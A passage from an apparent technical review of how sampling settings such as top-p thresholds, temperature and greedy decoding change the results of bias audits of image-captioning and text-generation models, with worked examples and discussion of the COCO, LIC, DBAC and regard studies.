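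This explains why a low threshold can have opposite effects on race and gender words. A race word is usually less likely than another way of continuing the caption, so a low threshold excludes it. A gender word is often the most likely continuation, so it remains in the captions, and the likelier gender appears more often than the model's probabilities imply.

A low threshold favors the single most likely token, which may not belong to the most likely group if that group's probability is split among several words. Suppose a model gives "man" a probability of 0.40, "woman" 0.30, "girl" 0.16 and "lady" 0.14. The words for women have a combined probability of 0.60, yet at p = 0.4 every caption uses "man". At p = 0.6, "man" is still more frequent, with 57% of captions to 43% for "woman". The words for women become more frequent than "man" only above p = 0.7, when "girl" is also included.

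Machine translation provided early evidence of the majority effect. *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) compared beam search with sampling for German-to-English translation. Sampling recovered 35 percent of the cases of "she" and 33 percent of "her" in the reference translations, while beam search recovered 4 and 2 percent. This comparison exaggerates the role of decoding because the two methods did not use equally trained models. Roberts and colleagues trained the beam-search model for only a third of one pass through the data so that the overall translation scores would match.

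Roberts and colleagues' tests with fully trained models are more informative. Beam search and lower temperatures shifted pronouns towards whichever kind was more common in the training data. That meant male pronouns in English, but in German it meant "sie", which can mean "she", "they" or "you", so the same methods increased the share of pronouns that the researchers counted as female.

The effect extends beyond gender. A reader may take "the worker knew the answer" as a complete sentence until it continues "was wrong". *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous* (2021) measured how often a language model's continuations fitted each reading of such sentences, and found that with a smaller nucleus or a lower temperature, they fitted the more common reading even more often.

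### Averages over many pictures

A real captioning model produces different token probabilities for each picture, and a group's descriptor rate is the average over all its pictures. Suppose half the pictures in a group have the probabilities of group A in the constructed example and half have those of group B. The average rates at top-p thresholds of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 are then 0, 8.3, 13.2, 10.8 and 9.6 percent. The rate now rises over two settings instead of one. With hundreds of pictures, the descriptor would become available at a different threshold for each, so the average rate would change more gradually.

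That curve can take many shapes. If the descriptor enters late for most pictures, the rate may rise all the way to p = 1. If the descriptor is already the most likely word in most pictures, the rate falls throughout. A mixture of the two can produce a dip in the middle or more than one peak.

At least 14 of BLIP's 109 captions of Asian people mentioned race at every setting, including p = 0.5. For some portraits, then, the words ranked above each word leading to the descriptor must have had a combined probability of less than 0.5. For others, the descriptor may have become available only at higher thresholds.

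Averages can also hide the majority effect. Che, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, had the text model Qwen2.5-7B write short stories about people in 60 occupations:

| Sampling setting | Stories with a female protagonist |
|---|---|
| Full distribution | 78.6% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 79.3% |
| Temperature 0.5, top-p at 0.9 | 80.5% |
| Greedy decoding | 81.7% |

The shares move towards the majority by only three points in total. If every story had involved the same choice between 78.6 percent female and 21.4 percent male, greedy decoding would have made all the protagonists women. The change was probably small because the stories differed by occupation. In occupations where the model leaned towards a man, greedy decoding made the protagonist male more often, which largely offset the increase in women elsewhere. The overall share can therefore stay almost constant while individual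 occupations become more stereotyped.

Che and colleagues focused mainly on diffusion language models, which fill in blanks across a text in an order the sampler chooses. In one such model, LLaDA, the default sampler drafts a word for every blank and keeps the drafts with the highest probabilities, so a less likely pronoun is less likely to be kept. LLaDA assigned a 66 percent probability to a story's manager being a woman, yet its default sampler produced a female manager in only 21 percent of stories. BLIP writes from left to right and has no such step, so these larger effects do not apply to its captions.

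A larger study of ordinary text models suggests that decoding settings have small effects on averages. For *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024), Thaler, Köksal and colleagues collected more than three million responses about 220 occupations from three versions of OLMo 7B. They compared sampling from the full distribution with top-k at 40, top-p at 0.9 and a temperature of 0.7. The decoding setting and the type of prompt had statistically significant effects on the share of responses about women, but together explained less than 3 percent of its variation.

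The finding is good evidence that switching between common settings need not change the overall gender share much. It is weaker evidence about individual occupations, because a regression on the female share measures a shift in one direction. If a lower temperature made nurses female more often and mechanics male more often, the two changes could largely cancel out. Thaler and colleagues also did not test thresholds below 0.9, and the majority effect is strongest at low thresholds.

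### Temperature moves the entry points

Temperature changes the word probabilities before top-p sampling makes its cut. At temperature t, the odds between two words are raised to the power 1/t, as Che and colleagues state for this kind of sampling. At a temperature of 0.5, odds of 60 to 40 (1.5 to 1) become 2.25 to 1, or about 69 to 31, so "woman" enters the nucleus above p = 0.69 instead of 0.60.

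Lowering the temperature quickly widens even a narrow lead. By the formula above, a lead of 52 to 48 becomes 69 to 31 at a temperature of 0.1. *SPAGBias* (2026), a study of how language models associate places with men or women, reports that temperature had little effect on most of the models tested. A DeepSeek model was more sensitive, and near a temperature of zero it often favoured the higher-scoring answer even when the answers for a man and a woman were almost equally probable.

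Applying temperature before top-p gives the following results for the two constructed groups. The entry point is the value p must exceed before "an", and with it the descriptor, becomes available.

| Temperature | Entry point, A | Entry point, B | Rate at p = 0.9, A | Rate at p = 0.9, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.896 | 0.961 | 7.4% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 0.789 | 0.882 | 12.2% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.750 | 13.6% | 8.1% |
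| 1.5 | 0.503 | 0.593 | 13.2% | 9.4% |

A low temperature raises both entry points, so a threshold of 0.9 excludes group B's descriptor at a temperature of 0.5. A high temperature lowers the entry points but also makes the competing words more likely, so group A's rate is slightly lower at a temperature of 1.5 than at 1, while group B's continues to rise.

At still higher temperatures, top-p sampling hardly restricts the choice of tokens. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, counted the tokens that remained available to ten text models at p = 0.9. The median was 2 at a temperature of 1 and about 90,000 at a temperature of 2. *Top-nσ* (2024) proposes avoiding this by keeping only the tokens whose scores, before conversion to probabilities, lie within a set number of standard deviations of the highest score. Temperature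 divides all the scores by the same number, so the same tokens remain at every temperature. Top-k sampling also keeps the same tokens, because temperature does not change their ranking.

The order of temperature scaling and the top-p cut also matters. According to Roush and colleagues, Hugging Face, vLLM and SGLang apply temperature first by default, while llama.cpp cuts first. Cutting first keeps the nucleus the same at every temperature. In the constructed example, at p = 0.9 and a temperature of 0.5, cutting first gives a rate of 7.1 percent for group A and 2.1 percent for group B. Applying temperature first gives 7.4 percent and zero, so two people using the same model, threshold and temperature could disagree about whether the model ever names group B.

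Accuracy tests may not reveal this difference. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) compared both orders on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1, reversing the order changed model accuracy in the main experiment by at most 4 percentage points. Accuracy on such questions depends mostly on the most likely answers, whereas a descriptor rate can depend on a word near the edge of the nucleus.

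Default temperatures also vary. In July 2026, La Rosa found a default of 0.6 for one Llama model, 0.8 in llama.cpp and 1 in the OpenAI and Anthropic interfaces. An audit that reports p = 0.9 without a temperature therefore leaves a wide range of possible results. Across the temperatures in the table, the rate for group B ranges from zero to 9.4 percent.

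## COCO captions and later audits at a single sampling setting

Wolfe and Caliskan captioned every portrait at five top-p thresholds, which let them see how BLIP's descriptor rates changed. Six other audits of captioning models mention no such comparison in the paper or abstract, and only one states which decoding method it used. The six audits cover racial descriptors, gender words and subtler differences in wording, and the sampling setting can affect each of these differently.

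### Race words in COCO captions

Zhao and colleagues used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with five human-written captions each. Li and colleagues also used it to test BLIP. The captioning models in Zhao's study date from 2021 or earlier, but later audits still use the study's labels.

Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, produced those labels by examining 28,315 people in 15,762 photographs. Three workers judged each person's gender expression and rated the person's skin tone on a six-point scale. Zhao and colleagues treated the first three points as lighter and the last three as darker, and used skin tone as a stand-in for race. They classed 61.0 percent of the people as lighter-skinned and 8.1 percent as darker-skinned. The workers were unsure or disagreed about the rest.

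Zhao and colleagues then searched the human captions for words such as "Caucasian", "African", "Asian" and "Hispanic". Caption writers had used a racial descriptor for 0.03 percent of people who appear White and 0.54 percent of people who appear Black, or 18 times as often. These rates are approximate because they combine descriptors from COCO's training captions with skin-tone labels from its validation photographs, which assumes that both sets show the same mix of people.

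The next test was whether models trained on these captions repeated the pattern. Five of the six models (FC, Att2in, DiscCap, AoANet and Oscar) produced no racial descriptors. The sixth, Transformer, produced 2 racial descriptors and 12 cultural ones. In 10 of those 14 cases, none of the human captions for the photograph contained such a descriptor. One caption mentioned a Mexican restaurant, but the photograph showed a crowded farmers' market.

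### What zero descriptors can show

A rough calculation shows how unlikely the zeros would be if a model had learned the human writers' rates exactly and wrote one caption per photograph by sampling from the full distribution. The racial analysis covered 10,969 photographs, of which 1,096 showed people with darker skin. If those people count as Black and the others as White, the model would on average produce about six racial descriptors for the first group (1,096 × 0.0054) and three for the second (9,873 × 0.0003). It would produce none for either group about once in every 7,000 times it captioned the full set.

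Chance is therefore unlikely to explain why five models produced no descriptors. Either the models gave race words less probability than the human captions would justify, or the decoding method kept those words out. Greedy decoding would omit a race word whenever another word was more likely, even if the model had learned the human rates perfectly. Zhao and colleagues do not name their decoding method, so the zeros could have either cause.

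Zhao and colleagues considered whether race words were too rare for the models to learn. "Japanese" appears 69 times in the training captions and never in AoANet's captions. Two words that are about as rare in the training captions do appear in AoANet's: "uncooked" (88 times in training) appears twice, and "soaked" (61 times in training) appears 6 times. Zhao and colleagues conclude that rarity does not fully explain the missing race words.

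That conclusion is sound, but the comparison does not show that AoANet failed to learn "Japanese". A rare word like "uncooked" might still be the most likely word for a few pictures, such as one of a raw pizza, while "Japanese" might be plausible for many pictures but never the most likely word. Greedy decoding would then occasionally produce "uncooked" but never "Japanese", even though the model had learned both.

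The zeros are also weak evidence about the disparity between groups. With one caption per photograph, a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.27 percent for people with darker skin and 0.03 percent for people with lighter skin. The model could therefore name one group nine times as often as the other at the setting tested.

In their introduction, Zhao and colleagues write that the older captioning systems did not learn racial descriptors. Their results support the narrower claim that those systems did not produce them at the setting used. They similarly warn that a failure to find bias in their other tests does not prove there is none.

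One of those other tests measured the tone of captions for 876 photographs matched for visual content. Human captions were slightly more positive about people with lighter skin, scoring 0.073 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.059 for people with darker skin. The gap was no larger in the models' captions, mainly because most of them were close to neutral. Decoding that favors the most likely words also favors bland captions, so it may have removed some of the difference the test was meant to detect.

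Zhao and colleagues trained each type of model five times from different random starting points and reported how much the caption-quality and wording results varied. Their error bars therefore include variation between training runs, but not the effect of a different sampling setting.

### Gender words and the Equalizer

Gender words are common enough in captions that an audit can count errors as well as mentions. *Women also Snowboard* (Hendricks, Burns and colleagues, 2018) introduces the Equalizer, a captioning model designed to choose these words based on the person rather than a nearby laptop or snowboard. It adds two goals to ordinary training. The model should give words for women and words for men equal total probability when a mask hides the person, and make the correct gender much more probable than the other when the person is visible.

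Hendricks and colleagues scored the resulting captions on two measures, Error and Ratio. Error is the share of captions that describe a woman as a man or the reverse. Ratio is the number of captions with only female words divided by the number with only male words. On a balanced set of 1,000 COCO photographs, Error fell from 20.3 percent for a standard model to 8.1 percent for the Equalizer. Ratio rose from 0.597 to 0.973, close to the human captions' ratio of 1.0.

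Some of the improvement came from the Equalizer's more frequent use of neutral words such as "person". In a set of photographs whose human captions nearly always mention gender, the standard model described men correctly 86.2 percent of the time, called them women 5.7 percent of the time and used a neutral word 8.1 percent of the time. For the Equalizer, the figures were 75.9, 5.6 and 18.5 percent. The Equalizer described women correctly 74.6 percent of the time, compared with 62.8 percent for the standard model.

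The training goals concern probabilities, but Error and Ratio count the words a decoder picks, so the same probabilities can give different scores depending on how the decoder picks. In a hypothetical example, a model captions two photographs of women. For the first, it gives "man" a probability of 0.45, "woman" 0.35 and "person" 0.20. For the second, it gives "woman" 0.45 and "man" 0.35.

| Sampling setting | Error, first photograph | Error, second photograph | Neutral word, either photograph |
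|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Top-p at 0.7 | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Full distribution | 45% | 35% | 20% |

If four in five photographs resemble the second one, Error is 20 percent with greedy decoding, 46 percent at p = 0.7 and 37 percent in the full distribution. If four in five resemble the first, the figures are 80, 54 and 43 percent. Sampling therefore raises Error for a model that usually ranks the right word first and lowers it for one that usually ranks the wrong word first. The neutral word is available only in the full distribution, so an auditor using greedy decoding or p = 0.7 would never see it. Ratio also depends on the setting, because a low threshold exaggerates majorities.

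The gender labels are a separate weakness. Hendricks and colleagues took them from the human captions, labelling a photograph "woman" if at least one caption used that word and none used "man", and the reverse for "man". Zhao and colleagues later compared 5,413 such labels with their workers' judgments. The labels matched the judgments for 66.3 percent of photographs and contradicted them for only 1.4 percent. The remaining 32.3 percent could not reliably be given a single gender label, for example because the person was too small or the picture showed both men and women.

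### Bias in the rest of the caption

A caption can get the gender word right and still follow a stereotype in everything else. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, proposed a metric called LIC (Leakage for Image Captioning) to detect this. It works in four steps:

1. Replace every gender word in the model's captions with a blank marker.
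2. Train a classifier to guess the person's gender from the remaining words. Its score is its average confidence in the right answer, with wrong guesses counting as zero. Pure guessing gives 25 on a scale of 100, because the classifier is right half the time with a confidence of one half.
3. Do the same with human captions of the same pictures, after replacing any word that the model never used.
4. Subtract the human score from the model's score. A positive result means that the model's captions reveal more about gender than the human captions do.

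With the main version of the classifier, all nine models that Hirota and colleagues tested had positive gender scores, from 3.7 to 11.8. The Equalizer scored highest. In their tests, it reduced Error from 12.9 to 7.7 percent compared with its own baseline but raised LIC from 7.2 to 11.8. Hirota and colleagues suggest that pushing the model to get gender right also led it to add words associated with that gender, such as "suit" and "tie" for men, even when the picture did not show them.

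Hirota and colleagues interpret a positive LIC as bias that the model adds beyond what is in its training data. The decoding method can also make LIC positive. Suppose human writers mention an umbrella for 60 percent of women and 40 percent of men, and the captions contain no other clue to gender. The classifier identifies gender correctly 60 percent of the time with a confidence of 0.6, so the human captions score 36. A model that has learned these rates exactly and samples from the full distribution also scores 36, so LIC is zero. With greedy decoding, the same model mentions the umbrella for every woman and no man. The classifier is then always right, the model's score is 100 and LIC is 64.

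Human captions for an image vary because different people wrote them, but a model with a deterministic decoder always produces the same caption for that image. Some of the amplification that Hirota and colleagues measured could come from this mismatch. They do not state a decoding method, so the mismatch's contribution is unknown. The comparison between the Equalizer and its baseline is more reliable if both used the same method, because the mismatch then affects both scores.

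The threshold may also affect LIC through vocabulary. Raising p usually makes a model use more distinct words, so step 3 removes fewer words from the human captions, which may raise the human score and lower LIC. Across the nine models, Hirota and colleagues found lower LIC scores where vocabularies were larger, but vocabulary size accounted for only about 15 percent of the variation. Nobody has tested whether the same holds for one model at several thresholds.

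For skin tone, LIC scores ranged from 4.5 to 8.6. Hirota and colleagues did not mask race words, because COCO captions seldom contain any. That was reasonable for their captions, but at a setting that produced more race words, the classifier could predict skin tone directly from those words. The metric would then combine how often captions name a group with how they otherwise describe it, although it separates the two for gender.

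### A metric with a direction

If a model writes "a woman is holding a knife" too often, it may be adding knives to pictures of women or calling people with knives women. LIC cannot distinguish these two errors. Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, proposed DBAC (Directional Bias Amplification in Captioning), which measures each error separately. The paper appeared at the computer vision conference WACV in 2026.

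To measure whether objects influence gender words, DBAC first masks the object words and trains a classifier to guess the object from the rest of the caption. It then multiplies the classifier's success by how often the gender word appears in the captions and divides by how often the object appears in the pictures. With M as the result for the model's captions and H as the result for human captions:

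DBAC = (M − H) / (M + H)

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means the model amplified the bias. Nair and colleagues applied the metric to 13 captioning models, including BLIP, using 10,780 COCO photographs. In an appendix analysis with classifiers trained only on COCO captions, eight models amplified the influence of gender on objects and five, including BLIP, reduced it. Three of the 13 models were not trained on COCO captions, so their scores measure a difference from those captions, not amplification.

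Because word frequency is part of the formula, the sampling setting can change the score directly. Suppose "woman" appears in 30 percent of human captions, and the classifier does equally well on human and model captions. DBAC is −0.09 if the model writes "woman" in 25 percent of its captions, and +0.08 if another threshold raises that share to 35 percent. The same model would therefore score as reducing bias at one threshold and amplifying it at the other.

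Nair and colleagues criticized LIC because its scores change with the language encoder inside the classifier, and they tested both metrics with ten encoders. Hirota and colleagues had considered LIC robust to this choice, although the lowest gender score fell from 3.7 to −0.8 with one of their own three encoders. Both studies checked how to score a fixed set of captions, but neither regenerated the captions at another sampling setting.

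BLIP's DBAC score for gender is uncertain because it is reported inconsistently. In one experiment, the score for the influence of objects on gender is 9.98 on a scale of 100. In the appendix, it is −9.98 and labeled as the influence of gender on objects.

### Newer models and Brazilian faces

Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, audited six general vision-language models, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. In-context learning means showing a model a few examples before the real task, in this case captioned pictures. They tested whether examples of only men or only women would change the model's errors on the next picture. They reported using greedy decoding in all experiments.

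The main measure is the error rate for pictures of men minus the error rate for pictures of women. A caption counts as wrong if it uses the wrong gender or both genders, and as correct if it uses no gender word. Xiang and colleagues also report how often captions reveal gender, so readers can tell whether a low error rate comes from accuracy or neutral wording.

When given no examples, the models' errors on COCO differed little between photographs of men and women. The gaps ranged from −1.69 to 0.19 percentage points on 2,130 photographs, half of men and half of women. One photograph changes the gap by 0.09 points, so the largest gap was 18 photographs, and four of the six models had gaps of two or fewer. For three models, the gap reversed direction on a second dataset, and Xiang and colleagues therefore warn against judging a model by one dataset. The warning is sensible, but the second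 dataset had only 119 photographs of each gender, and each of the three reversed gaps was a single photograph.

Adding eight examples of men shifted five of the six models towards more errors on women in COCO captions. Adding eight examples of women shifted four of the six in the opposite direction. In a separate test, Xiang and colleagues compared the probabilities of "his" and "her" directly after phrases such as "the doctor and". The gaps in that test were far larger, reaching 45 points in one model. The test needs no decoder, but it counts only which pronoun is more probable, not by how much.

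*When AI Describes Race?* (2026) examines racial descriptors with a Brazilian dataset, TSE, that records both how people identify themselves and how others identify them. The abstract reports that the models, besides treating white as the default, captured Brazilian identities poorly, but it gives no rates. The sampling setting matters for this finding too, since a model may never write a Brazilian racial term either because it has not learned the term or because the term never ranks high enough for the decoder to pick it.

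### The settings that the audits state

| Audit | What it measures | Decoding method | p | Temperature | Captions per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendricks and colleagues, workshop version | Wrong gender words, ratio of women to men | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Zhao and colleagues | Racial descriptors, quality, wording | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated |
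| Wolfe and Caliskan | Racial descriptors | top-p sampling | 0.5 to 0.9 | not stated | 1 at each threshold |
| Hirota and colleagues | Clues to gender and skin tone | not stated | not stated | not stated | 1 |
| Nair and colleagues | Direction of bias amplification | not stated | not stated | not stated | 1 |
| Xiang and colleagues | Wrong gender words | greedy decoding | does not apply | does not apply | 1 for each set of examples |
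| *When AI Describes Race?*, abstract | Racial descriptors | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated |

The entries describe only what the papers state, which may not be everything the researchers recorded. Zhao and colleagues, for example, released their code, which may specify a decoding method. But the paper alone doesn't show whether its zeros come from a decoder that always picks the most likely word or from one that samples, and a zero would mean something different in each case.

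### The case for one deterministic setting

Greedy decoding is useful for an audit because it gives the same caption each time, apart from small numerical differences between computers, so another researcher can check the result picture by picture. Greedy decoding also let Xiang and colleagues attribute any change in a caption to the examples rather than to a random draw.

Sampling more captions in each run also takes more computation. For COCO alone, Xiang and colleagues combined four random ways of choosing examples with four numbers of examples and ran each combination five times, which produced 80 captions per photograph and about a million across the six models. Sampling ten captions per run would have produced about ten million.

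A deterministic setting may also match what users receive. If a description service uses greedy decoding, its users encounter descriptors at the greedy rate. However, a deterministic audit would not have described the default captions of the BLIP demonstration that preselected top-p sampling.

Greedy decoding cannot show how close the model came to choosing another word. If a set of examples raises the probability of a wrong gender word from 0.05 to 0.45 but the right word remains more likely, the caption does not change and the audit records no effect. A much smaller increase, from 0.49 to 0.51, is recorded as a new error because it makes the wrong word the most likely one.

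## Text models across the range of top-p: when the ranking of groups reverses

Most audits of captioning models use one sampling setting, but researchers have tested text-only models at more settings. The most systematic study, *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness* (Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), ran two early language models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, at nine values of p from 0.1 to 0.9. It measured how often the models wrote something negative about people of a given gender, race, religion or sexual orientation. For one pair of religions, the group that the models wrote about negatively more often depended on p.

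### Nine thresholds for GPT-2 and GPT-Neo

One set of prompts names a group and leaves the sentence unfinished, as in "The man worked as" or "The gay person was known for". A second set, BOLD, consists of sentence openings from Wikipedia, and Dhamala and colleagues used the ones about men and women. The models wrote 100 continuations of each prompt at each setting, and the researchers kept one sentence from each continuation.

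Two automatic tools then scored the sentences. VADER, which relies mainly on a list of emotional words, rated sentiment from −1 to 1, and a score of −0.25 or lower counted as negative. A trained classifier rated regard, meaning how well or badly a sentence makes the group look. Each group's result was the percentage of its sentences rated negative.

Changing p moved some results a lot and others hardly at all. The standard deviation of a group's result across top-p settings ranged from 0.03 to 7.71 percentage points. The largest standard deviation was 7.32 points for top-k and 8.84 for temperature. Across top-k settings, for example, the share of GPT-2's sentences about Asian people with negative regard ranged from 16.5 to 36.8 percent.

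### The reversal near p = 0.65

GPT-2 wrote fewer sentences with negative sentiment for Christian prompts than for Muslim ones when the top-p threshold was below about 0.65, and more when it was above. GPT-Neo's ranking of Black and White people reversed in a similar way under top-k sampling, at a k of about 250. An auditor who tested GPT-2 at p = 0.5 would therefore disagree with one who tested it at p = 0.9 about which religion the model treats worse.

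Earlier researchers were unlikely to notice that the ranking of groups can reverse. Of the ten fairness studies that Dhamala and colleagues tabulate, five used top-p at 0.9 or 0.95, two used other methods, and three did not state a setting.

The evidence for a true reversal is weaker than it looks in the chart, because Dhamala and colleagues give no margin of error. The prompt set they extended originally had ten sentence openings per group. If they kept that number, each group had 1,000 sentences per setting, and with about 30 percent negative, chance alone could separate two equally treated groups by up to 4 points. The two religions had similar regard results at both 0.7 and 0.8. The ranking reversed on sentiment, which was the less reliable measure. On 164 badly written sentences, sentiment had a correlation of 0.51 with human judgments, compared with 0.72 for regard. A cautious reading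 is that GPT-2 had no stable ranking of these two groups, which is reason enough to distrust a ranking from a single threshold.

Top-p sampling can reverse a ranking of groups when one group's negative words are few and likely while the other's are many and individually less likely. In an invented example, a sentence about group X can end in "leader" (probability 0.50), "saint" (0.15), "fraud" (0.12), "liar" (0.12) or "thief" (0.11), and a sentence about group Y can end in "scholar" (0.45), "fanatic" (0.30) or "teacher" (0.25).

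| p | Negative endings, group X | Negative endings, group Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 27% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 30% |

At p = 0.6 only group Y gets insulted. At p = 0.9 all the words are available, and group X fares slightly worse.

### Why the gap narrows as p rises

Dhamala and colleagues also averaged the differences between related groups, such as men and women or the three religious categories. The average difference tended to fall as p, k or temperature rose. In the examples below, the difference shrank because negative sentences became more common for both groups and increased faster for the group that had started with fewer.

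| Model and change | Group | Negative regard before | Negative regard after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, higher p | Christian | 14.2% | 34.9% |
| GPT-Neo, higher p | Atheist | 37.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-2, higher temperature | Women | 15.6% | 28.1% |
| GPT-2, higher temperature | Men | 26.6% | 32.9% |

The gap between Christians and atheists fell from 23.4 to 10.6 points, and the gap between women and men fell from 11.0 to 4.8. An auditor who reported only these gaps would describe the higher top-p settings as fairer, even though the model wrote more negative sentences about every group in the table.

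A count of individual words shows the same pattern. As p rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of negative words in GPT-Neo's sentences increased from 0.34 to 1.67 percent for Christians and from 2.26 to 2.63 percent for atheists. This is consistent with low thresholds exaggerating majorities. If the most likely continuations are mild for one group and harsh for another, a low p keeps the groups' shares of negative words far apart, and a higher p moves both closer to their shares in the full distribution.

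However, part of the narrowing may come from the measurement. At p = 0.1, the nucleus contains a single token whenever the likeliest token has a probability of at least 0.1, so many of the 100 continuations of a prompt are probably identical. In the extreme case, ten prompts give only ten different sentences per group, and two groups with the same underlying rate of 30 percent would differ by about 16 points on average by chance. With 1,000 independent sentences each, they would differ by less than 2. The average gap would therefore shrink as p rises even for a model with no bias. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap also narrowed on BOLD, which has far more prompts. But it makes the large gaps at low thresholds hard to trust.

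Dhamala and colleagues found that more varied text was also more negative. They measured variety by how evenly the three-word sequences in the output were distributed. The correlation between this measure and the share of negative sentences was above 0.83 on the prompts that name groups and above 0.90 on BOLD.

They report no such link between negativity and quality as rated by human readers, but their figures are less clear. Across the six temperatures, three of the four correlations lay between −0.84 and −0.88, meaning that the settings with worse writing also had more negative sentences. Some of the negativity at high settings may therefore come from degraded text rather than from the model's associations with the group.

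### When variety looks like bias

A year earlier, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Societal Biases in Language Generation*, compared four decoding methods on the text models GPT, GPT-2 and XLNet: greedy decoding, beam search with 16 partial texts, top-k sampling at k = 40 and a temperature of 0.7, and top-p sampling at p = 0.95. The comparison covers more methods but only one value of p, so it cannot show where the ranking of groups reverses.

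To measure regard, Sheng and colleagues generated 1,000 sentences per group with each sampling method. They reported no regard results for greedy decoding or beam search, because these methods always produce the same output for a given prompt, so ten prompts yield only ten sentences per group. The table gives the difference between two groups' shares of negative sentences, first with top-k and then with top-p sampling.

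| Difference in negative regard, in points | GPT | GPT-2 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black minus White | 11 → 5 | 11 → 10 | 9 → 6 |
| Gay minus straight | 9 → 9 | 35 → 22 | 29 → 17 |
| Man minus woman | 3 → 4 | 10 → 6 | 12 → 4 |

With top-p sampling rather than top-k, seven of the nine gaps are smaller, and negative sentences are more common in 16 of the 18 combinations of group and model. Both results agree with those of Dhamala and colleagues. No pair of groups switches rank, though, so changing the sampling method does not always reverse the ranking. Top-k sampling also had the lower temperature, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the cutoff.

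Other measures gave the opposite result. Individual fairness, for example, measures how much the sentiment of a completion changes when the country in a prompt such as "People from Syria are" is swapped for another. By this measure, beam search and greedy decoding looked least biased and top-p sampling most biased. For GPT-2, beam search and greedy decoding both scored 0.19, top-k scored 0.32 and top-p scored 0.36, where zero means no bias. The number of distinct words in the output rose in nearly the same order, from 845 with beam search to 3,443 with top-p.

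Sheng and colleagues concluded that diversity can confound bias measures, and a simple calculation shows why. They generated one completion per prompt for this test, so the score is an average difference between two single completions. Suppose a model is equally likely to write a sentence scoring 0.5 or −0.5 about any country. Two random completions then differ by 1 half the time, so the measured bias is 0.5 even though the model treats every country the same. A decoder that always produced the same bland sentence would score zero. XLNet with beam search came close to that, with completions such as "Raven is known for her work."

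The two studies' findings are therefore compatible, although one associates more random sampling with smaller gaps and the other associates it with more bias. The first compares the averages of two groups, in which random variation largely cancels out, while the second compares individual sentences, in which it adds up.

Randomness can also hide a real difference. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on criminal sentencing in Chinese cases, changing one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex, and compared temperatures of 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the models gave less consistent sentences, but fewer details had a statistically significant effect. Hu and colleagues warn that the randomness may mask bias. With a fixed number of cases, more random variation makes the same average difference harder to detect, so the number of significant effects can fall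 without any change in how the model treats the groups.

### Temperature, length and a table of results by setting

Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, found another reversal when they varied temperature instead of p. With ten new tokens per text, GPT-2's texts about men were more toxic on average than its texts about women at a temperature of 0.6, but less toxic at a temperature of 1.

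On BOLD, the ratio also rose with text length, from 1.07 at 10 tokens to 1.43 at 50. On a set of short templates such as "The woman is the most", it varied between 1.22 and 1.39 with no clear trend. A ratio of 1.07 is so close to 1 that a small change could reverse the ranking, and Akyürek and colleagues report no margins of error. Texts about Sikhism were 18 times as toxic as texts about Hinduism at 10 tokens and 3.8 times as toxic at 40, but such a ratio can swing widely when the second group's average is close to zero.

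Their remedy is to publish a table with one row for each combination of prompts and settings and one column for each measure. They filled in an example for GPT-3, with five texts per prompt. Each number is the result for women divided by the result for men. A higher number is better for regard and sentiment but worse for toxicity.

| Prompts | Temperature | Tokens | Regard | Toxicity, Detoxify | Toxicity, Perspective | Sentiment, VADER | Sentiment, DistilBERT |
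|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD | 1.0 | 10 | 1.03 | 1.83 | 0.85 | 1.25 | 0.98 |
| BOLD | 1.0 | 30 | 1.04 | 1.62 | 0.83 | 1.21 | 0.97 |
| BOLD | 0.6 | 10 | 1.01 | 1.60 | 0.84 | 1.19 | 0.97 |
| BOLD | 0.6 | 30 | 1.04 | 1.61 | 0.83 | 1.27 | 0.97 |
| Templates | 1.0 | 10 | 0.99 | 1.22 | 1.30 | 0.98 | 1.39 |
| Templates | 1.0 | 30 | 0.99 | 1.31 | 1.29 | 1.04 | 1.19 |
| Templates | 0.6 | 10 | 1.02 | 1.46 | 1.41 | 0.98 | 1.17 |
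| Templates | 0.6 | 30 | 0.98 | 1.88 | 1.36 | 1.07 | 1.31 |

On BOLD, changing the temperature or length never moves a ratio across 1, but the two toxicity tools give opposite directions in all four rows. On the templates, changing these settings reverses the direction for regard and VADER, though only where the ratio is already close to 1. For GPT-3, the choice of scoring tool therefore mattered more than these settings did. The example table has no column for p, but one would be easy to add.

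Automatic toxicity scores can also be high for texts that don't insult the group in the prompt. Akyürek and colleagues found such texts, including one in which a bride is the victim of a crime. A setting that produces more violent stories about women would raise the toxicity score for women even if the stories never disparaged them.

### Code that names a group

A bias score for computer code comes closer to a descriptor rate. In *Uncovering and Quantifying Social Biases in Code Generation*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave code-writing models a prompt with two finished functions, one that finds bad cars and one that finds delicious apples, followed by the first line of a third, such as one meant to find "sick people" by ethnicity. Annotators labelled the model's code biased if it checked for a specific group, such as "asian" or "black", and acceptable if it only repeated a word such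 as "ethnicity". Liu and colleagues then trained a classifier on these labels, and the bias score is the percentage of completions it classifies as biased.

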